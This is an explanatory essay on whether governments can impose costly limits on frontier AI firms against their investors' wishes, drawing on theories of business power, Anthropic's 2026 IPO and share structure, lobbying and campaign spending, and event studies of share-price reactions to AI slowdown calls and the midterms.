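# Can governments discipline frontier AI firms against the wishes of their investors?

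## What disciplining a company means, and who owns the frontier AI firms

Governments routinely make companies do things that cost their owners money. Public commissions cap electricity prices, banking supervisors require banks to fund themselves with more shareholder money, and courts occasionally break up monopolies. In 2026, politicians, researchers and some company bosses began to ask whether a government could do something similar to the frontier AI firms, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These firms include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI.

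To discipline a company means to make it obey a limit that lowers its expected profit and that its owners would have rejected. This excludes much regulation. A safety rule that requires only what a company already does costs its owners nothing, and a licensing scheme that keeps out smaller rivals may even make them richer. A government still disciplines a company when it imposes a limit that the chief executive asked for but the shareholders would have voted down.

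State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It takes legal authority, information about what the company is doing, staff who can make sense of that information, and the will to persist once the drawbacks appear. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) start from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability of carrying out one's own will despite resistance. They then list what a state could do to an AI company, such as fine it, restrict its access to chips, cut its data centres off from the grid, or make it submit to outside safety tests. These powers are formidable on paper, but a company that keeps its models closed also keeps regulators from seeing how they work. OpenAI, for example, declined to disclose the size, hardware or training compute of GPT-4. A government whose economy leans on the technology industry also has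 reason to fear that a company will move abroad.

### Managers and investors

In September 2026, the views of AI firms' managers and investors visibly diverged. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026) described how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI called for slower AI development, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over the dangers. Many investors still saw AI as possibly the opportunity of a generation.

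It is harder to say how far apart the two groups were. Gil Luria, an equity analyst at D.A. Davidson, did not think investors would necessarily mind the calls. He said they would have reason to if the companies gave up listing their shares, buying more compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and training new models, but "that's not what they're saying". In *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, Randall (2026) pairs this remark with the $517 billion of compute that Anthropic had committed to buy in the eleven months to August, which somewhat supports Luria's view. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a stock-market listing "ill-advised" for now.

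In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals did, but would take on the rest of the slowdown only if the whole industry did. Sincere and cynical managers could both hold that position, since a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. A government can limit all the rivals at once, and the effect on an investor then depends on what else the investor owns. Somebody who owns shares only in Anthropic probably loses less from an industry-wide limit than from a limit on Anthropic alone, while a company that sells chips to every frontier firm loses more.

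Fried and Mills (2026) reported in *AI's rebellion phase* that a small group of highly paid researchers had repeatedly clashed with their executives, and that any deal the companies struck with Washington would have to satisfy these employees too.

### Structural and instrumental power

Investors who dislike a government limit on a company can fight it or put their money elsewhere. Political scientists distinguish between these two kinds of influence. Instrumental power is the influence a business gains through deliberate action, such as lobbying, campaign money and lawsuits. Structural power is the influence it has because the economy depends on its investment, even if it never lobbies.

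The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that private companies in a market economy decide what to produce, where to build and how many people to hire, yet voters hold the government responsible for the results. Because a government can only offer companies inducements to invest, not order them to, officials learn to anticipate what business needs and give business a hearing that no other interest group gets. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

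Lindblom's 1982 article *The Market as Prison* describes the mechanism more starkly. When a government adopts a policy that lowers expected profits, companies invest less, people lose work and the government loses support. This punishes the government even if each firm is only looking after its own accounts, with no conspiracy or intent to punish. Legislators who foresee these effects abandon the policy before proposing it. That makes structural power hard to study, because the evidence for it is often the absence of a law.

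Taken as a whole, Lindblom's argument implies more than is true, since American governments have passed plenty of laws that business strongly opposed. David Vogel, in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), pointed to the years around 1970, when Congress passed strict laws on air pollution and workplace safety. He argued that the political power of business rises and falls with public confidence in the economy, because voters who feel prosperous are more willing to make companies pay. Lindblom's mechanism also requires investment that can still go elsewhere, and a power station that is already built cannot move. Frontier AI firms fall somewhere in between, because their data centres cannot move but their researchers can.

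In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper explained the variation by public attention. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which managers care about enormously and most voters ignore. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed, because they had capable lobbying organisations and because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise. These advantages shrank once voters started paying attention, since politicians could then win votes by opposing business. Takeover rules can also shield managers from shareholders, so the winners in Culpepper's cases were managers, sometimes at investors' expense.

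AI is no longer a quiet political issue. In September polls collected in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". In November, voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *The AI industry's week from hell* (Basu and Berkowitz, 2026). If Culpepper is right, the industry should find it hard to win an open vote on a pause, meaning a binding stop on training more capable models, but much easier to influence the drafting of the technical threshold that decides which models the pause covers. Public attention does less to counter structural power, because a voter who fears AI may also fear a recession.

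### What the firms are worth, and what they owe

The structural power of frontier AI firms depends partly on how much money is invested in them. This is easiest to see with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because in November 2026 it became the first company devoted purely to AI to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares in its IPO at $83 each for about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). At the same time, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of non-voting stock to seven technology companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. The previous IPO record was the $85.7 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97, up 17%, according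 to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). By 3 December they stood at about $120, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

Estimates of the company's total value vary widely, and much of the gap comes from which shares are counted. The $1.5 trillion figure at the offer price is fully diluted, meaning it includes the shares that would exist if every option and convertible note turned into stock. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* page showed $1.27 trillion on the first day, even at a higher share price of $96, apparently because it left those potential shares out. At $120 a share, the two methods give roughly $2.2 trillion and $1.6 trillion.

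The revenue behind these values is recent. Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, and by October its revenue was running at an annual rate of $81 billion. It also reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes most of the first-half loss to an accounting charge, which arose because convertible notes became more valuable as the share price rose. He calculates that the company's cash flow in that half was positive.

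Anthropic's commitments are larger still. It has signed purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, which is about eleven times its annual revenue at October's rate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due from 2031 to 2045. Anthropic must pay some of it even if it doesn't use the capacity. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time.

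This imbalance matters for the choice of limit. A deployment limit, a binding restriction on releasing or using an existing model, would cut Anthropic's income but not its bills. A pause on training would spare current sales, at least at first, but the company would keep paying for chips it had meant to train on. Neither would necessarily bankrupt the company quickly, though shareholders would take losses on the first day. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and the share sales raised almost $118 billion more before expenses. By a rough estimate that ignores wages and all other costs, this would cover the scheduled commitments for a little over two years with no revenue.

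It is harder to tell how a new rule would affect investors in the other frontier AI firms. SpaceX's shares jumped after its listing, then fell below the offer price within weeks. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh 2026) put the company's value at around $2 trillion in October, when it reported its first profit since listing, driven by its AI business. SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses, so its share price doesn't reflect AI alone. OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027, so outsiders have no daily share price from which to estimate the cost of a new rule. Microsoft and OpenAI's own nonprofit foundation each held a little over a quarter of the company when it restructured in October 2025. Google belongs to the listed group Alphabet, where a limit on Gemini models would affect only one of many products, and its advertising business could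 absorb a loss that might ruin a company that sells only models.

### Who holds the shares

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to the final prospectus (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Together they had invested about $51 billion, and at the offer price their paper gain was about $260 billion. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert to raise its stake to 23.6%.

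Google and Amazon are shareholders in Anthropic, but they also supply its computing capacity, resell its models and sell competing models of their own. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. If a government barred Anthropic from selling its newest model, Google's stake would fall in value and its fees would shrink. A long enough ban might also put Anthropic's payments for capacity at risk. But some of Claude's customers would probably move to Google's Gemini, so Google might well lobby against a ban on all AI firms and do rather little about a ban on Anthropic alone.

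The remaining owners are more conventional. Each of the seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. Fortune (2026) listed the venture firm Spark Capital as an early backer and predicted that the listing would make hundreds of employees millionaires. Those employees include the researchers who have argued for caution.

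Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of its offering for small savers, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, and index funds in American 401(k) retirement plans will give others exposure over time. British savers could already invest in the company through investment trusts. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* (2026) listed Baillie Gifford US Growth with 7.5% of its assets in Anthropic and the better-known Scottish Mortgage with 2.6%. Each of these holdings is small, but together they mean that a rule aimed at a few very rich companies also affects people's pensions, and opponents of such a rule are likely to raise this.

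### How much say shareholders have

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company has five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

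| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, together at most 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
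| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they will generally be unable to affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote". The trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, picks most of the directors. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; one seat is empty. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is as strong as it looks, since the founders and employees together can overrule it, and thinks it resembles a good-governance body more than an AI safety body. The founders' share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and the trust would then matter more.

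So investors cannot outvote the people who run the company. They can still sell their shares, which lowers the value of employees' stock and makes the next funding round more expensive. They can also sue. Delaware lets anyone who holds at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares challenge in court how the directors balanced shareholders' interests against the public benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that public benefit status might lead some investors to value the stock lower. But the shares sold above the proposed price range, either because buyers admired the mission or because they expected it to have little effect on their returns.

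These arrangements govern dealings between Anthropic and its shareholders. They give Anthropic's managers room to accept a limit that shareholders strongly oppose, and perhaps to ask for one, but they don't stop Amazon from lobbying senators against it.

### Four questions for a precedent

Governments have disciplined utilities, banks and internet companies with very different tools, and people who cite these cases tend to pick whichever one supports their argument. Asking the same four questions about each case makes it harder to cherry-pick.

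A limit binds a company if it makes the company do something it would not otherwise have done. A price cap above the market price does not bind, and neither does a rule that regulators decline to enforce (lawyers call this non-enforcement forbearance).

The change in a company's value is a better measure of what discipline cost its investors than the size of a fine, because a company may pay a fine and carry on as before. An event study estimates that change by comparing the share price after a piece of news with the price that the movement of the whole market would predict. The method needs publicly traded shares and news that surprises investors, so it will not work on OpenAI while the company stays private, and it understates the cost of any rule that investors expected.

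How much a limit costs a company's owners depends partly on how long it lasts. Anthropic's commitments run to 2045. An investor who thinks over that sort of period can wait out a rule that the next government will probably repeal, and the share price may hardly move on the day the rule arrives. A limit can therefore bind completely for a year and cost the owners very little.

Whether a limit counts as discipline also depends on what the state gave in return. Owners have often accepted limits in exchange for benefits such as a monopoly or a promise of rescue in a crisis. If they come out ahead, the limit was not discipline. Frontier AI firms want electricity, chips, government contracts and protection from antitrust suits, so a government can bargain with them as well as threaten them.

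## How investors' objections reach a government

Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot outvote its founders, and shareholders do not vote on laws. Investors who object to a limit have to work through something officials care about, such as voters' savings, economic growth, campaign funds, court rulings or the tax base. These routes take anywhere from minutes to years, and a determined government can ignore some much more easily than others.

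### Falling share prices and pensions

Investors can object through the stock market without organising. When traders hear of a possible limit on AI firms, they expect lower profits and sell. The loss spreads to people who never chose to buy AI shares, because index funds hold every large company in proportion to its value. At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla together made up roughly a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Nvidia alone made up about 7%.

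On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, so an American with $10,000 of retirement savings in a fund tracking the index lost about $440. The seven companies lost a combined $1 trillion or so in market value, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). That was around a third of the $3 trillion loss that *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reported for the whole American market.

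Losses on this scale also affect people who own no shares, because shareholders who feel poorer spend less. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, estimated that Americans cut their annual spending by about 3.2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A lasting loss of $3 trillion would therefore reduce spending by about $96 billion a year, or 0.3% of US output. A finance minister would notice that, but it would not cause a recession by itself.

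Legislators have sometimes given way to a fall in the stock market. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the government's bank rescue, and the S&P 500 lost almost 9% that day. Four days later the House passed an amended version. But credit was also becoming scarce, and companies could not borrow to pay their bills. In April 2025 President Trump suspended most of his new tariffs after a week of falling share prices. He said he had been watching the bond market, where the government's borrowing costs were rising sharply.

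Falling AI shares don't necessarily put that kind of pressure on a government. During the November sell-off, nervous investors moved into government bonds, and the yield on ten-year Treasury debt fell to 4.84%, a two-month low, according to a CNN report in KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*. The government could therefore borrow more cheaply while its richest companies lost value. Share ownership is also very unequal. About 58% of American families held some shares in 2022, but the richest tenth held nearly nine-tenths of the total value.

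### Withheld investment and slower growth

Lindblom's structural power works through investment, and AI companies are investing heavily. The five largest American builders of data centres, known as hyperscalers, are Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) reported a Bank of America forecast that they would spend $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027. ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market* (2026) cited a calculation by the bank ING that AI investment accounted for roughly a third of American economic growth in 2026.

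Estimates of this kind depend heavily on how economists treat imports. When statisticians measure output, they count a new data centre as investment but subtract the imported chips inside it, so the construction adds more to American growth than the chips do.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If the hyperscalers spent $795 billion again in 2027, they would be building as fast as before, but their contribution to growth would fall to roughly zero. A limit could therefore slow the economy without cancelling any project under way, if it led companies to drop next year's planned increase of $285 billion. Some of that money would go abroad or pay for imports, but the increase equals about 0.9% of US output, and few governments would ignore the loss.

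Investors in the hyperscalers might mind slower AI progress much less than the government would. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, argued in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) that hyperscalers could respond to a slowdown by halting construction and using what they had already built. Their revenue would keep rising while their spending fell. He compared this to Amazon's cutback in warehouse building after the pandemic, which greatly increased its cash flow. Nvidia would not benefit in the same way, because its revenue comes from other companies' spending.

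When investment falls, the central bank can limit the damage to the economy by cutting interest rates. In September 2026 traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates because inflation was too high, and a smaller building boom would have helped to reduce it. The threat of losing investment also has little force where voters don't want it. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose data centres in their area. Texas, where Google, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI have all invested heavily, elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a temporary moratorium on new data centres.

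### Are the AI firms too big to fail?

A company is too big to fail when its collapse would hurt so many others that people expect the government to rescue it. The phrase comes from banking and entered the AI debate in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company hoped for a government "backstop", meaning a guarantee that would help it borrow to pay for chips. She withdrew the remark within hours. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

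Altman's position was not entirely clear. In October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres and to offer loan guarantees to makers of electricity grid equipment. Altman had also told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. At the time OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and annualised revenue of about $20 billion.

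David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, promised there would be no federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier companies, so others would replace one that failed. This argument makes sense for a single badly run company but is weak for an industry-wide pause, which would affect all of them at once.

An AI company's collapse would differ from a bank's because the company has no depositors who can demand their money overnight, and a new owner could run its models and data centres. After the telecoms bubble burst in 2001, WorldCom and many other carriers went bankrupt. Their fibre-optic cables stayed in use, and the government rescued none of the large carriers. The risk falls mostly on those who have lent against future AI revenue. During the November sell-off, insuring $1 million of debt issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cost almost $127,000 a year,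 based on the record price in a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). If banks and pension funds hold enough of this debt, a government that imposes a pause might soon have to rescue them.

A rescue would also give the government power over the company. When the US Treasury rescued General Motors in 2009, it forced out the chief executive and took about 61% of the shares. Investors who want a public guarantee should therefore expect to give up some control in return, though they would much prefer not to.

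### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies and their investors lobby all the time, mostly out of public view, and their success depends on who has to approve what they want. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, despite strong support for the ban among technology investors. In December the industry needed to persuade only President Trump, who signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

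Campaign money is meant to influence what Congress does. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of them that were active on AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million.

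The AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before the general election. More than a quarter of the money went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier nominee.

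After that the groups became cautious. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that, as of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The election results mostly bore him out, though AI's results have to be separated from the cryptocurrency industry's. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto spending in one Ohio Senate race made up $64 million of the losing total. White's race-by-race figures allow a separate count for AI.

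| Race | AI money | Candidate's result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1m for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1m for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; $612,000 against her later | Lost |
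| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary; $600,000 against his Republican opponent | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Won |

This comes to about $10 million, and roughly three-quarters of it backed losers. The money behind Rutinel and against Buckhout came from groups that want more regulation, and the money for Ricketts came from Public First, so Leading the Future has no win in the table. Among competitive general-election races, Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline".

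The results don't show that AI money hurt these candidates. Democrats won almost everywhere that night, and most of the candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Mollman notes that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them, but Republicans support data centres much more than Democrats do, so party could explain this too.

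White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the candidates the super PACs backed in safe seats all won. Small donations to candidates who were sure to win may still buy a hearing, and they let the groups boast of a high success rate, but they don't frighten anybody. A super PAC's influence depends largely on lawmakers believing it will end their careers, and Sherrod Brown is returning to the Senate despite the $64 million spent against him in Ohio.

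### Lawsuits

A company, a trade association or a shareholder can ask a judge to strike down a limit or suspend it while the case continues. Federal judges serve for life and don't have to worry about polls, so this channel is the best one for an unpopular industry. Even a weak case can help the challengers, because delay is often what they need. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose climate risks. It suspended the rule within a month because of lawsuits, and stopped defending it after a change of president.

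Lawsuits threaten an agency most when it stretches an old law to cover a new technology. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. They have much less room to overturn a limit that Congress has clearly written into law.

Shareholders can also sue the company. Directors who slow down voluntarily have to justify the lost profit, and companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk an antitrust case. Directors who obey a law have a far better defence, so cautious managers have a reason to want a binding rule.

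### Threats to move abroad

A company can warn that it will take its jobs and taxes elsewhere. Finance and industry ministers tend to take the threat seriously, particularly in a small country with one very large company, as Switzerland found when the bank UBS threatened to leave.

AI companies have warned governments that regulation could drive away business or talent. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI told California that SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His veto message began by mentioning that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out models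 by their size and cost. A year later he signed a lighter law, and the companies stayed in California.

Threats to withdraw a product are easier to carry out than threats to relocate. In 2021 Google threatened to switch off its search engine in Australia over a law on paying for news, but did not do so. In 2023 Meta blocked news on its platforms in Canada over a similar law and kept the block in place. Meta gave up little revenue by dropping news, while Google would have given up its search business in Australia.

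A frontier AI firm that moved out of the United States would leave behind its largest customers, most of its data centres and many of its researchers. Moving its headquarters would not free it from rules on sales either, because governments usually apply those to anyone who sells in their territory. The warning that Chinese companies will overtake American ones if the government imposes a limit is more persuasive, because it does not depend on any firm moving.

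### How to measure what investors fear

Fama, Fisher, Jensen and Roll made the event study famous in 1969 with a paper on stock splits. It puts the comparison between a share and the market into a simple formula:

**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

The part in brackets is the return expected from the movement of the whole market. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average daily drift. Researchers estimate both from a period before the news, often 120 to 250 trading days. Suppose a share with a β of 1.5 and no drift falls 7% on a day when the market falls 2%. The expected fall is 3%, so the abnormal return is −4%, which is a loss of $64 billion for a company worth $1.6 trillion.

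An abnormal return means little unless it is large compared with the share's ordinary daily swings. Researchers usually look for at least twice the standard deviation of past abnormal returns. They also need an event that doesn't coincide with other news, because the formula cannot separate the effects of the two.

Investors usually react to changes in how likely a rule is, before its adoption is certain. If a rule would halve a company's value and investors raise their estimate of its likelihood from zero to 10%, the share price should fall by 5%. The share price alone therefore can't show whether a small fall means that investors expect a mild rule or that they think a drastic one is unlikely.

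AI shares are an unusual case for the method, which treats the market as a whole as a neutral benchmark. AI news can now move the whole market, so subtracting the market's fall also removes part of the news's effect.

### September: the call for a slower pace

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. According to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and trying to bring in authoritarian governments. The heads of rival companies backed him that weekend.

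By late Monday morning the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers, had fallen almost 6% and Nvidia more than 3%. But Alphabet had risen almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon had fallen 1.6%.

These gaps are more informative than the individual falls. Two shares with the same β and no drift have the same predicted return, so the difference between their actual returns equals the difference between their abnormal returns. Chipmakers generally have a higher β than Alphabet, but the market wasn't falling sharply enough for that to explain much of an eight-point gap.

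By that morning, oil had also passed $108 a barrel, the ten-year Treasury yield had touched 5%, and traders expected an interest-rate rise within days. This bad news could explain a general fall in technology shares, and it probably hurt heavily indebted data-centre companies more than most, but it doesn't explain why Alphabet rose. Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax the same day, which must have made investors think any binding limit was less likely.

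Traders probably expected less spending on chips. Luria doubted that the companies were really slowing down. By 6 October the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index was at a record high.

### November: the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and voters backed almost all the proposed local restrictions on data centres the same day. Two days later the Nasdaq had its worst day since April 2025. Reuters reported a $2.5 trillion loss for the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, while CNN reported the same figure for the broader Composite.

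| Index | 4 November | 5 November | Both days | 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +3.0% | −3.4% | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% | −2.9% | +0.3% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.4% | −5.5% | −4.2% | +1.1% |

The delay makes it harder to blame the election. Investors knew the results on Wednesday morning, and the main indexes went up. The Dow ended Thursday almost where it had been before the vote. But some investors evidently connected the results to chip and data-centre companies at once, because those shares fell on Wednesday. Vistra, an electricity company, fell 14%, and Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, fell 13%.

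By Thursday there was other news. South Korea's main share index had fallen more than 5% overnight, Qualcomm had missed its forecasts, and oil was rising again. The Nasdaq closed that day nearly 12% below its October record, and about 8 percentage points of that fall came before the election.

The S&P 500 fell partly because of AI, so it was a poor benchmark for AI companies. Event-study estimates that use it can mislead. Nvidia, the world's main supplier of AI chips, fell 9.3% on Thursday. Its abnormal return is −4.9% with a β of 1 but only −0.5% with a β of 2, which would imply that the news barely affected it. Alphabet fell 2.2%, but its abnormal return with a β of 1 is *plus* 2.2%. Comparing groups of companies directly is safer. Chipmakers fell 12.3%, about six times as much as Alphabet and Amazon.

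The investor fears described in the reports were mostly about delays to data centres. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the capacity that the industry expected to add in the United States in 2028. These fears concerned planning permission, so they are fairly weak evidence of how investors would respond to a limit on training or releasing models.

The market recovered quickly. Chip shares rebounded on Friday, even though a jobs report had made another interest-rate rise more likely, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq pares losses as chips recover, rate-hike fears linger* (2026). The Nasdaq regained only a fifth of Thursday's loss that day. But Choe (2026) reported in *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* that the following week CoreWeave jumped 24.7% in a single session and the American market came close to its level before the sell-off.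 The newly elected politicians had not yet taken office, so they had not reversed anything.

### 30 November: Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic's announcement seems like an ideal test of how investors react to caution, because it concerned one listed company and the training of one model. On 30 November, Amodei said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose roughly 7% at the open, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise may not mean that investors like caution.

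They may, but the 7% rise in Anthropic's shares is weak evidence for it. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, too short a time to estimate a reliable β or to know how much the shares normally moved in a day. They had jumped on their first day, and at midday on the previous trading day, "shares tied to Anthropic" were up 10.5%, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Gains 2% as AI and Chip Shares Rebound at Midday* (2026). A 7% rise is unremarkable compared with those moves. It was also measured at the opening price, which traders often correct by the close.

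There was also a rival explanation. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought some of the claims were overblown. An investor who believed them might have bought the shares because the company seemed further ahead than anybody had realised, and not been troubled by a six-week delay. Others might have reasoned that a company with plenty of customers for its current models would lose little by waiting.

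### Do markets veto regulation?

The pessimistic view is that when a government announces a costly limit, share prices fall and the government retreats. Some investors seem to take this for granted. Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services told Reuters that shareholders would demand continued growth from AI companies once they were listed. James Humphries of Mindset Wealth Management thought AI shares had "virtually zero margin of error" for a speed limit. The optimistic view is that investors fear losing ground to rivals more than they fear a limit, and would accept one that applies to every firm. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth argued that a credible safety framework would make long-term spending easier to finance, although he also called regulatory overreaction "the real risk".

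September's share prices are compatible with the optimistic view, but they have two possible explanations. Luria's is that Alphabet and Microsoft would save money by building less. The technology analyst Dan Ives thought that software companies, Meta and other model developers would catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. If Luria is right, the gain would survive a limit on the whole industry, but if Ives is right it would disappear, because the limit would also stop the other companies from catching up.

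Share price moves in November provide some evidence for choosing between these explanations. A state moratorium on data centres stops every company from building there, so it gives no developer a chance to catch up. Amazon, Meta and Alphabet still rose on the day after the election, which supports Luria's explanation. They fell the next day, although Alphabet and Amazon fell much less than the chipmakers. SpaceX, which owns a frontier AI developer, fell 9%, but investors were also reconsidering its chances of merging with Tesla.

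Owners of large, diversified technology companies would probably tolerate a limit that applied to every AI firm. Owners of companies that sell only models might too, but there is no share-price evidence on this yet. Owners of chipmakers would not, because a limit on all their customers is the worst kind for them. Several chipmakers, including Nvidia, also own Anthropic stock, and they are likely to oppose a pause in any political fight over one, whatever Anthropic's managers want.

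There is less evidence for an investor veto than its believers suppose. Governments retreated most clearly in 2008 and April 2025, when credit or government borrowing was in trouble, and AI shares can fall a long way without causing either problem. A fall in prices also has to last long enough to worry someone with a decision to make. The November slump was largely over within a week, and the new Congress does not sit until January.

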